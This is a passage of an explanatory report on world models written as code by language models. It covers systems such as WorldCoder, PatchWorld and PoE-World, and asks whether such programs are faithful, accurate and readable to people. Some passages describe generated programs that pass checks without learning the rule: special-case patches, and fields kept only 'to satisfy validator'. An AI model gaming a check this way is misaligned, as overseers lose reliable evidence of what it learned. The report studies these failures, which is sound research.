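# Faithful but unreadable machine-generated code hypotheses

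## Hypotheses written as computer programs

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what happens next, or what follows from an action. A chess program's world model is the rules of chess, while a self-driving car's world model estimates where the other cars will be in two seconds. The world model is often a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are accurate, but a person who looks at the weights learns almost nothing about how the network makes a prediction.

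The alternative is to write the world model as ordinary source code. Such a program, called a code hypothesis, states how some part of the world behaves, and a computer runs it to predict that behavior. Here is one about a corridor where a player can push a single box. Positions are whole numbers, and a step is +1 or −1.

```python
def predict(player, box, walls, step):
    target = player + step
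    if target in walls:
        return player, box          # a wall stops the player
    if target == box:
        if box + step in walls:
            return player, box      # a wall stops the box
        return target, box + step   # the player pushes the box
    return target, box              # the player walks
```

Given the positions of the player and the box, the program returns their positions after the step. It amounts to a claim about the world, which may be false. If the real box is bolted to the floor, the first push refutes the claim. Language models can now write such programs from experience. A person can then inspect the program behind each prediction, but may understand it no better than the weights of a neural network.

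### How a language model writes a world model

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early example, an agent for simple grid games. Its language model (GPT-4, long since superseded) writes a simulator in Python for the computer to run, and never predicts a move itself.

The agent starts by acting at random. At every step, it records the state before, the action, the state after, the reward, the goal, and whether the episode ended. A state is a list of objects with names, grid coordinates and a few properties, such as whether a door is locked. After at least ten actions, the agent prompts GPT-4 with a random sample of the record to write a program with two functions, one for the next state and one for the reward.

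Next the agent runs the program on the whole record. The program's transition function T must satisfy T(s, a) = s′ for every recorded step from state s through action a to state s′, and its reward function must pass a corresponding test. A near miss counts as a failure. The program's score h, between 0 and 1, is the share of recorded steps it reproduces.

Complex programs usually need several rounds of repair. In each round, the agent sends GPT-4 a faulty program with steps it got wrong and asks for a corrected version. The new program may be better or worse than its parent, so the agent builds up a tree of candidates and must decide which to repair next. Tang and colleagues treat this choice as a gamble. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each candidate's chance of becoming a perfect program at the next repair. The distribution starts as Beta(1 + 5h, 1 + 5(1 − h)), where h is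 the fraction of the record that the program reproduces. A program that reproduces 80% of the record starts at Beta(5, 2), with a mean of about 0.71, and one failed repair lowers the mean to about 0.63. The agent draws a random number from every candidate's distribution and repairs the candidate with the highest draw, so it mostly repairs promising programs but sometimes tries neglected ones. The search ends when a program reproduces the whole record, or after 50 rounds with the best program so far.

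Early on, many different programs fit the record equally well. WorldCoder therefore also requires that, according to the program, some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to a reward. For example, if the goal is to open a door with a key that the agent has not yet found, the agent may adopt a program in which touching the key earns a reward, try it, and correct the program afterwards. Once a program meets both conditions, the agent plans by running it forward on imagined actions. If a prediction fails, the agent adds that case to the record and starts repairing the program again.

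In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent built its world model from the first 50 actions, using about $15 worth of language-model calls. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data almost surely included descriptions of Sokoban, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, but a baseline agent that had the same background knowledge and reasoned in words before each move solved only about 15% of the basic levels. The worlds were also easy, since they were fully visible, had no randomness, and were built from discrete symbols.

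By June 2026 the approach had spread to board games, web pages, graphical interfaces and command lines. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite one project with more than 45,000 generated environments. They recommend using code when the rules are fixed and a programmer could write them down, and using a language model directly as the world model when prediction depends on common sense or broad knowledge.

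Readability was one of the original reasons for choosing code. Tang and colleagues argue that people can inspect and understand the agent's knowledge because high-level programming languages are made for people to read, and they give the Sokoban program as an example. Their case for readability depends on the choice of language, since neither of WorldCoder's two conditions concerns a program's length or clarity, and the experiments measure learning speed, cost and transfer between games.

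### Why safety researchers want explicit hypotheses

An error in a world model can lead an agent that plans with it to take a harmful action. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works on the subject and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe, since errors can also enter through the observations, memory, planning or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable", meaning that software can check their properties by logical reasoning. Two larger research programmes also aim for hypotheses that people can examine.

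The first is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that it meets a written safety specification. Such a proof holds only relative to a world model. If the model leaves out the fact that a certain molecule is poisonous, a proof that the system never poisons anyone can't be trusted. Somebody therefore has to check the model, so Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be interpretable, with its relevant parts open to audit or to monitoring during use. The AI system being tested can remain opaque.

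"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 is a black-box simulator. Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have audited in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires safety in every possible world.

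Dalrymple and colleagues include programs written by language models on this scale as a promising route. They suggest that such programs may be "interpretable by default" if the language model learned from code by human programmers, or if some procedure keeps the program translatable into natural language and back. They place the method at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. A model written as code reaches level 3 only if experts have read and understood it. They also doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose that the model instead include a range of things a person might do, without predicting which, and that safety be required under all of them.

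The second programme is Scientist AI, the proposal of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide it into two parts. A world model generates theories about the causes of what the system has observed, as logical statements in natural or formal language. A separate inference machine takes a question and returns a probability, which approximates the average of the answers that the theories give, with more weight on the more credible theories. The weight of a theory T after data D follows Bayes' rule with a penalty on length:

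P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T))

Here L(T) is the description length of the theory, the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed language. Each extra bit halves the theory's weight, so if a theory is 20 bits longer than its rival, the data must be about a million times more probable under the longer theory for the two to be equally probable given the data.

Bengio and colleagues expect these theories to be interpretable for the same reason that human science is, because a preference for compact explanations favours a few causes with simple links between them. They do not expect the answers to be interpretable, since the inference machine is a neural network. They compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but anticipates a splash by an intuition that is hard to put into words. Similarly, the rules of Go fit on one page of code, but strong play takes a large neural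 network. They also acknowledge that a theory could, as a last resort, contain the weights of a specialised neural network. The formal language permits this, and only the penalty on length discourages it.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, filled in the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which allows hypotheses in natural language, mathematics or code. The paper treats a causal model as a program that takes any variable and returns the function that fixes its value, and it again favours shorter programs exponentially. Bengio and colleagues also remark that many programs can implement the same causal model. Such programs make the same predictions, so the data give no reason to prefer a clear program to a muddled one.

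In this design, a neural network called the Predictor assigns probabilities to statements, and an Explainer proposes statements that might explain the matter in question. The Predictor scores each proposal, and the system can return the proposals along with its answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likens the Predictor to a network of theories that a user can query, with the Explainer supplying explanations in natural language. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, goes further, requiring predictions to flow through an interpretable causal structure.

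Bengio and colleagues are more guarded in the technical paper. The Predictor may also answer directly, without explanatory statements, and they concede that the network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) adds that the meaning of a hidden variable might drift away from the words that name it. A reader would then understand every sentence of an explanation and still be misled.

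### Faithful, accurate and intelligible

A hypothesis can be written as code and still be unreadable, although it is natural to assume that code is readable.

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), call an explanation of a model faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A code hypothesis is faithful only if it is the computation that produces the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. Similarly, the tariff posted beside a parking machine is faithful if the machine calculates each fee from it, even if the tariff is out of date. WorldCoder's program is faithful, within limits that the next section sets out, because the planner runs it to get its predictions. A theory in Scientist AI is not faithful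 when the neural network answers directly, because the network only approximates what the theories imply.

A hypothesis is accurate if its predictions match what happens. Running it as a program does not make it accurate. If the box turns out to be bolted down, the corridor program is still faithful but inaccurate.

A program is intelligible, or readable, if a given reader can learn from it in a given time how it behaves and why. The reader and the time both matter. For example, income tax law is the rule that actually determines a tax bill, and a tax lawyer with a free afternoon can work out from it why the bill went up, but most taxpayers with ten minutes cannot.

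One part of intelligibility is simulatability, Zachary Lipton's term in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) for how easily a person can work through a model by hand to its output, or take in the whole of it. The corridor program is easy to simulate, and anyone can work through two steps in a minute. Suppose the player is at 3, the box at 4 and a wall at 6, and the player tries to step right twice. On the first step, the target is 4, where the box stands, and position 5 is free, so the player moves to 4 and the box to 5. On the second, the wall at 6 stops the box, and nothing moves. But Lipton also points out that no kind of model is inherently simulatable, because a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

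The same holds for code. A programmer can print any trained neural network as a Python file, with billions of numbers followed by a few lines that multiply and add them. The file is a faithful code hypothesis, exactly as accurate as the network but no easier to understand. When people call code readable, they have in mind code by a person who chose helpful names, split the problem into sensible parts and kept it short. A language model that learned from such code may well reproduce those habits, which is the hope behind "interpretable by default". But WorldCoder's search rewards a program only for matching the record and leaving the goal within reach. By 2024 it could already produce programs of more than 150 lines, compared with nine for the corridor.

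## What running the program guarantees

WorldCoder's planner gets every prediction by running a program, so the program is necessarily an accurate account of where the predictions come from. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar et al., 2023) made the same argument about language models that answer questions, and an early version of the paper called its method "faithful-by-construction".

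In chain of thought, a language model writes out its reasoning before its answer, but nothing forces the answer to follow from that reasoning. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which John has 13 Lego sets, sells some at $15 each, buys 8 video games at $20 each and has $5 left. The question is how many sets he still has, and the correct answer is 2. The model's reasoning arrived at a total of $200, but the model then answered 0, a number that doesn't appear in the reasoning. To address this weakness, Lyu and colleagues had the language model translate each question into a program, which an ordinary interpreter ran to get the answer. The program may still contain a mistake, but the mistake is then in its text, where somebody can find it.

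On some tasks, a model's final answer often departs from its reasoning. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a tool that computes bounds on how likely a language model is to break a given rule. On a secure-coding task, two mid-sized reasoning models often drafted safe code in their reasoning, but the tool certified the final answer as risky after 22% of those drafts for one model and 49% for the other. On a toxicity task, where the safe course was to refuse, the figures were only 6% and 3%.

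Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation that completely matched a model's computation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the original. A code hypothesis meets this standard because it is both the explanation and the thing being explained. But every computation meets it in the same way, whether or not people can read it.

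### Three programs for one lamp

Suppose a lamp has two switches, a and b, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and is lit exactly when the switches differ. Here are three code hypotheses about it.

```python
a != b                                                     # program A
max(0, a+b) - 2*max(0, a+b-1)                              # program B
2*max(0, 0.5*a+0.5*b) - 0.5*max(0, 4*a+4*b-4)              # program C
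```

Program A compares the switches. Program B is a neural network with two units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The first unit in B counts the switches that are on, and the second gives 1 only if both are on. The network's output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. Program C is the same network with different weights. The results of the three programs follow, where 1 means the lamp is lit and 0 means it is dark.

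| a | b | Program A | Program B | Program C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | same: 0 | 0 − 2×0 = 0 | 2×0 − 0.5×0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | different: 1 | 1 − 2×0 = 1 | 2×0.5 − 0.5×0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | different: 1 | 1 − 2×0 = 1 | 2×0.5 − 0.5×0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | same: 0 | 2 − 2×1 = 0 | 2×1 − 0.5×4 = 0 |

C matches B because max(0, cz) = c × max(0, z) for any positive number c. Halving the weights going into the first unit and doubling the weight coming out of it leaves the output the same, as does multiplying the second unit's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4. Since c can be any positive number, infinitely many versions give the same output.

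All three programs are right about every setting of the switches, and whichever one the computer runs is a faithful account of the predictions it produces. But some are much harder to read than others. Most people understand A immediately. A patient reader of B may notice that a+b counts switches and work out the rest. A reader of C can calculate all four outputs correctly and still not see that the lamp responds to a difference between the switches until they compare the results.

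### Printing a network as code

Program B is a miniature of the printed network described earlier. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) gives the standard formula for a feed-forward network, in which numbers pass through a fixed series of layers:

h_i = max(0, W_i h_(i−1) + b_i) for each hidden layer i, and output = W_k h_(k−1) + b_k

Here h_0 is the input, k is the number of layers, W_i is a table of weights, and b_i is a list of constants. Writing out each table number by number produces a long list of lines like program B.

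Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, did this, which they call unfolding, for thousands of small policies (rules for choosing actions). One unfolded policy drives a car out of a valley in a standard toy task. Its first line is `y0 = 0.969*s[0] - 30.830*s[1] + 0.575`, where s[0] and s[1] are the car's position and speed. Two similar lines follow, and the program takes the action with the highest total. A reader can manage three such lines, but an unfolded network with 20,000 weights has 20,000 such constants.

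In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) count a neural network as already being a program, written in a small language whose instructions add layers and units.

But some networks have weights that are easy to decode. In late 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the ball-and-paddle game Breakout, in a single reply and without tools. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave those weights to two language models, which could analyse the numbers but not run the network. Each model translated the weights into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the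 paddle there. Only 815 of the weights are nonzero, whereas a network trained on the game in the usual way uses nearly all of its weights, most of them small fractions.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in 21 language-task networks written by another team's language model. In these networks, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The readers of the Breakout network were language models, so the experiment does not show that a person could have read the weights. It does suggest that a hypothesis's readability depends on how it is organised, whether it is written as code or as weights.

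### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only what the computer executes. The computer skips comments, and renaming the variables wouldn't change how it runs the program. Here is program A again.

```python
def lamp(a, b):
    both_on = (a != b)     # the lamp needs both switches
    return both_on
```

The function returns the correct output for all four inputs, but a reader who trusts the comment and the variable name will learn the wrong rule. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their main experiments ensures that the natural-language comments match the code beside them. This matters because most readers look at comments and names first.

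A program can also look simple because most of the computation happens elsewhere. Kohler and colleagues print a script of about a dozen lines that loads a saved policy from a file and uses it to choose an action at every step. Anyone who programs can follow the script, but they can't tell from it why the car turns left or right, because the policy is in the file. Calls to neural networks and imported libraries hide computation in the same way, although a well-known function, such as one that sorts a list, does less harm because the reader already knows what it does.

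Constants fitted to data are a subtler case, since they do stand in the text. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents programs that choose between rules for ordering jobs. One of them prefers the job with the most work remaining if

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

where AO measures how many operations are available and ST how much their durations vary. The signs are informative, and the paper reads them sensibly: this rule wins when many operations are available and their durations are similar. But no line of the program explains why one weight is 0.84 and another 1.84. The reason lies in the training that produced the numbers. The paper calls its programs more interpretable than neural networks because they are designed to be human-readable, and leaves studies with human subjects to future work.

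Some systems average the predictions of several programs, so no single program is the source of a prediction. Suppose a system gives a weight of 0.7 to "the lamp is lit if the switches differ" and 0.3 to "the lamp is lit if at least one switch is on". With both switches on, the system predicts a lit lamp with probability 0.3, a number that neither program produces on its own. The faithful hypothesis is the whole set of programs with their weights. In a system such as PoE-World (covered in the next section), that set can contain a great many small programs.

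The guarantee is also easy to misapply when a program imitates another system, because it covers only the program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that behaved as much like the network as possible. If the program drives the car, it is a faithful account of the driving but not of the network, which may reach similar decisions by other means. Similarly, program A imitates program B perfectly, even though B never compares the two switches.

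Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the formula's scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a model can reproduce the scores by using race even if the formula never does. The Breakout translations are better evidence about the original network because the translators worked from its weights and could not simply copy its behaviour.

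A program shows how a prediction came about, but not why the language model wrote that program. Lyu and colleagues state that they do not claim the writing step is interpretable.

### Passing every test and losing the game

An answer can be the exact result of running a faithful program and still be wrong. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a system that solves mathematics problems with code prepared in advance, using a language model only to restate the question. Someone asked it for the probability of rolling more than 4 with a fair die. The code had no branch for "greater than", so it counted zero matching outcomes and returned 0 instead of 1/3.

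Some papers use "faithful" in a way that hides this possibility. *Logic-LM* (2023), which has a language model translate puzzles for a logic solver, claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) calls a program unfaithful if it misrepresents the puzzle. It discards programs that leave no possible answer or more than one, but keeps those that give a single wrong answer. Both papers address what this report calls accuracy.

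Researchers usually check a world model's accuracy by comparing the program's predictions with recorded experience. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, tested how much a perfect result proves. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, since superseded, received the rules of a board game and a sample of random games. It wrote the rules as a Python program and had up to five rounds to repair it. A program passed if it reproduced every step of about 40 random games. A standard planner, which tries out many continuations before each move, then used the program to play against an opponent with the same planner and the true rules.

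The main game was a small relative of chess on a 5×5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if neither general has been captured after 100 moves. Only 5% of random games lasted that long, and the tiebreak decided 2.5% of all random games. By the paper's estimate, it decided about half of the games between competent players. That estimate looks high, since only 28% to 43% of such games reached the limit in the paper's separate measurements, but competent players clearly reach it far more often than random ones.

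The table gives the scores against the opponent with the true rules, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Program used by the planner | Games | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rules | 2,400 | 0.495 |
| Written by hand, tiebreak missing | 2,400 | 0.404 |
| Written by the language model from rules without the tiebreak | 1,080 | 0.345 |
| Written by the language model from the full rules | 2,400 | 0.471 |

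The two hand-written programs differ only in the tiebreak, so that one rule accounts for the loss of 0.091 between them (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117). The language model wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed the test, all on samples where the tiebreak never decided a game. These nine played even worse than the weaker hand-written program, perhaps because they contained other small errors. All 20 programs written from the full rules passed, and they played almost as well as a player using the true rules.

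The program without the tiebreak was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner considered. It was also faithful throughout. When the planner predicted a draw at move 100, that was because the code returned a draw.

If a rule's effect is visible in a fraction r of random games, a test of N independent games misses it with probability (1 − r)^N. For the tiebreak, r is 0.0253, so 40 games miss it 36% of the time and 200 games about 0.6% of the time. Aguilar Martín multiplies this probability by the harm from lacking the rule to get the expected harm, which for 40 games is about 0.36 × 0.091, or 0.03 points per game.

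More games helped to detect the error but not to correct it. In 120 further runs, each round of repair used a fresh sample of 40 to 200 games, and none of the programs gained the tiebreak rule. Aguilar Martín then discovered that the error messages had been cutting off the relevant evidence. The corrected messages showed the expected result beside the program's own, but 12 more runs still failed. A few trials with models from two other families also failed, though a stronger model may infer the rule. When the prompt stated the rule, the language model included it on the first attempt.

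Random tests can also leave parts of a program unchecked. A language model wrote a program for a version of tic-tac-toe where neither player can see the centre square, without information about this restriction. The program predicted every move's result correctly, but its function for what a player can see was right only 2% of the time. The test of moves missed this error because it never ran that function.

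Producing these failures took some deliberate design. Aguilar Martín tried six other rules in Connect Four and the chess-like game, and found none that was both rare in random play and important in skilled play. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect a planner. Random testing may be enough for many small games whose rules are fully stated.

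The study also contains a small argument for readable code. Aguilar Martín decided whether a program had learned the tiebreak by checking the code for a branch that handled it. Someone who knows the real rules can spot a missing branch without playing a game, but only if the code is clear enough to follow.

### When different programs fit the same data

If no game in the sample reaches the tiebreak, a program with the tiebreak rule and one without it make identical predictions about everything in the sample. Aguilar Martín gives a short proof that any score based only on those predictions must be equal for the two programs, so no learner can tell from the sample which is right. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. A reason to prefer one program has to come from somewhere else, such as the written rules or a penalty on length.

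An observer who has never seen the lamp with both switches on cannot tell whether it lights when the switches differ or when at least one is on. Seeing the lamp with both on would settle the question. Programs A and B agree on all four switch settings, but if somebody replaces the switches with dimmers and turns both to 0.5, A predicts a dark lamp and B a lit one. Programs B and C agree on every number that anyone could enter, so no observation of the lamp can distinguish them.

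Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, expect the same difficulty with programs fitted to human behaviour, where an automated search can produce different programs that predict the same choices. They suggest using brain recordings as further evidence. Two such programs may involve different hidden quantities, such as the value a person places on an option, and the recordings could show which quantity is actually present in the brain. The equivalent for the lamp is to open the wall and look at the wiring. If the circuit has a part that counts the switches, program B is closer to the mechanism than program A, although A is much easier to read.

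## How generated programs become unreadable

A clear program and a muddled one that makes the same predictions fit the recorded data equally well, so whether people can read a code hypothesis depends on the process that wrote it. That process may let the program grow too long, or optimise it until its steps no longer match anything a reader would recognise. It may also obfuscate the program, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand.

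### Special cases

When WorldCoder's program predicts the wrong result for a recorded step, the agent asks a language model for a corrected version. Suppose the corridor has an icy patch at position 7, and anyone who steps onto it slides one position further. In the record, a player steps right from 6 and ends up at 8, but the corridor program predicts 7. Either of these repairs, placed just before the program's last line, fixes the error.

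```python
    if player == 6 and step == 1:     # repair 1
        return 8, box

    if target == 7:                   # repair 2
        return target + step, box
```

Repair 2 implements the rule, while repair 1 covers only the case that failed. Both raise WorldCoder's score by the same amount, because the score counts reproduced steps. If the player later steps left from 8 and slides to 6, a program with repair 1 fails again and needs another special case. After enough such repairs, the program is a lookup table with one entry per recorded step. It is still faithful because it reproduces the whole record, but a reader learns no rule from it, and it cannot predict what happens in a situation outside the table.

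Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchWorld* that programs simulating text environments, such as a household, a web shop and the word game Wordle, can also range from lookup tables to compact rules. In each round of repair, their system shows a language model the current program with 16 of its most serious failures and asks for replacements. It adopts a replacement only if the error score falls. This score is the sum of 1 + σ/4 over all failures, where σ ranks how serious each one is.

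The system calculates this score on recordings kept out of the first prompt, so a program can't do well by memorising its first examples. But the 16 failures come from these same recordings. The rule therefore blocks a repair that does more harm than good elsewhere, but a special case written for one of the 16 still lowers the score. The finished programs contain some memorised text. Whenever the web-shop program lists search results, it reports exactly 50, and after every purchase it predicts a perfect score of 1.0.

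An actual lookup table can bring a hypothesis closer to the recorded text without improving its account of what actions do. Bai and colleagues also tested a version of PatchWorld that stores the outcomes of training steps and returns the stored text whenever the same observation and action come up again. This raised the overlap between predicted and actual wording from 0.57 to 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet agents that used the predictions to choose actions succeeded in 72.9% of episodes, down from 76.4%. That 3.5-point drop is larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.8 points without the table and 2.3 with it.

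A strict test may make generated programs less readable. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested four versions of a coding agent that modeled unfamiliar puzzle games. One version had to reproduce every recorded screen exactly. He warns that exact matching may encourage over-engineering and draw the agent's effort towards incidental visual details. He also prompted that version and one other to simplify their programs by replacing special cases with shared rules.

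### Code that does nothing

Evolutionary search makes random changes to a population of programs and keeps the programs that score best. They tend to grow much longer without getting much better. Poli, Langdon and McPhee call this growth bloat in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (2008).

One of several explanations is that useless code protects the useful code around it. If a program has ten instructions, all necessary, a random change to any one of them will probably break it. If it also has 90 instructions that have no effect, for example because the program multiplies their result by zero, nine out of ten random changes land in the useless part and do no harm. The longer program leaves more working descendants, so useless code spreads even though it doesn't improve the score. Researchers usually counter this by penalizing length.

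Language models don't make changes at random, but they leave useless code behind too. Bai and colleagues print the program their system produced for each of seven environments, and several contain examples. In the program for a science game, opening an object triggers a check on whether the program already has a record of that object's state, but both branches then mark the object as open. The Wordle program has a function for checking a prediction against earlier guesses, and both of its return statements return "true".

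The household program keeps five fields with names such as `hypotheses`, `frontier` and `hidden_state`. According to a comment, they are there "to satisfy validator", the software that checks each program. They start empty, and the program copies them from step to step without using them in any prediction. It also records which drawers are open, but the function that writes the predicted text uses only the last action, the player's location and what the player is carrying. Code that doesn't affect the predictions takes the computer almost no time to run, but a reader has to understand it before knowing that it is safe to ignore, and could spend ten minutes on the drawer tracking alone.

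### Many small programs

A language model can write only so much good code in one go, so some systems assemble a hypothesis from many short programs. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, do this for Atari video games. Each program states one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies", and is silent about everything else. The system turns each program's output into a probability distribution by giving most of the probability to the value the program predicts and a little to every other value. Where a program is silent, all values are equally likely. The system then multiplies the distributions:

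p(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ × p₂(next state)^θ₂ × …

The exponents θ are weights, which the system fits to the recorded play, and it deletes programs whose weights fall below a threshold.

In a made-up example, two programs predict different horizontal speeds for the player. Program 1, with weight 1, predicts −2 because the player is pressing left. Program 2, with weight 2, predicts 0 because a wall is in the way.

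| Speed | Program 1 | Program 2 | Weighted product | Final probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 | 0.01 |

The combined prediction is that the wall blocks the player. If the weights were 2 and 1 instead, the player would most likely move left through the wall, even though neither program's text would have changed. Each program is easy to read on its own, but to explain a prediction a reader has to find every program that affects it and combine them by weight.

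For the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World's programs totaled more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's single program had fewer than 100. Much of the extra length described real features of the game. WorldCoder's program let the player fly around the map and predicted bullets that don't exist. On randomly chosen frames, PoE-World predicted the next state correctly 31% of the time and WorldCoder 10%. Programs can therefore grow without any fault in the search, because a complicated world may need a long description.

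*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) presents LeaPR, a system that generates functions and decision trees. Each function computes one number from the input, called a feature, such as the total value of the pieces on a chessboard. The decision trees then make the prediction by checking a series of conditions on the features, such as whether a certain number is below 3.5.

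Poesia and Sampaio generate the features in two ways. In the first, they train a set of trees, tell the language model which features proved most important, and ask it for more. In the second, they grow a single tree, find the branch with the most error, and ask for a feature that would separate the cases there. Features from the second method become more specialised as training goes on. An early chess feature that adds up the pieces takes 6 lines, and a later one that measures how close pawns are to promotion takes 51.

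A finished model has up to 1,000 features, and the code for a chess model can reach 50,000 lines, not counting the trees. There are 500 trees, each up to 50 levels deep, so a single prediction can involve 25,000 comparisons. In return, the best chess model was about as accurate as a neural network trained on 250 times as many positions.

Reading only a model's features can give a wrong idea of which ones it uses. Poesia and Sampaio trained a model to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. It classified every land bird correctly against a land background but only 84% of those against water. Some of its features measure the bird's colours, but its decision trees did not use them. They then calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. For one misclassified land bird, two of the top three features measured vegetation. The feature descriptions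 made this result easier to understand than a list of neural-network weights would have been. But Poesia and Sampaio needed a statistical summary of the program to find it, because nobody could follow 500 trees by hand.

Splitting a hypothesis into hundreds of pieces may also be unnecessary. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a single program for each Atari game. They gave the model the most informative moments of recorded play, such as collisions and disappearing objects, and a file describing the game's layout and controls. On test states from Montezuma's Revenge, the program predicted the player's exact position eight frames after the chosen action 16% of the time, against 5% for PoE-World's longer hypothesis. Mind-Studio had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the coordinates of the maze walls, and PoE-World did better on another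 game, Alien.

### How long it takes to read them

Line counts are available for some of these systems. For others, the only figures are for the language model's output, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). Mind-Studio allows up to 8,192 tokens per program. In PatchWorld, every reply from the language model contained a complete program, and the total output works out to an average of about 3,700 tokens per reply, or a few hundred lines.

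Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that programmers reviewed code effectively at 200 lines an hour or slower, catching more than half of the defects. The table applies that rate to the generated programs.

| System | What the program models | Size | Time at 200 lines an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WorldCoder | Montezuma's Revenge | under 100 lines | under 30 minutes |
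| PatchWorld | one text environment | about 3,700 tokens | 1 to 2 hours |
| Mind-Studio | one Atari game | at most 8,192 tokens | under 5 hours |
| PoE-World | Montezuma's Revenge | over 4,000 lines | over 20 hours |
| LeaPR | chess positions | up to 50,000 lines | up to 250 hours |

The last figure is more than six working weeks, and the reviewer would still miss many of the mistakes.

People do manage programs of this size. *V-GameGym* (2025), a dataset of small Python games, averages 283 lines and 12 functions per file. The human-written utilities in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) range from about 400 to 18,000 lines, counting only code that ended up in the finished program. But programmers seldom read 18,000 lines from start to finish, because they know what a utility is for and can go straight to the part that concerns them. Someone reading a code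 hypothesis to find out how a game works doesn't have that advantage.

Even a short program can be hard to understand, because it can behave in a great many ways. A program with 30 yes/no branches in a row, each depending on a different condition, has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible paths. Checking them all at one path per second would take 34 years.

How much this matters depends on whether the branches affect each other. If each one sets a separate quantity, such as the colour of a different lamp, a reader can read them one at a time and has only 60 outcomes to consider. If all 30 adjust the same quantity, the effect of one branch may depend on what the other 29 did. PoE-World partly reduces this problem by treating each property of each object separately, so a reader studying the player's speed needs to check only the programs that mention it.

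### Optimised code

A planner may run its world model thousands of times before choosing a move, so a fast program is useful. But a search that rewards speed or short code can merge steps and remove intermediate results that only helped people read the program.

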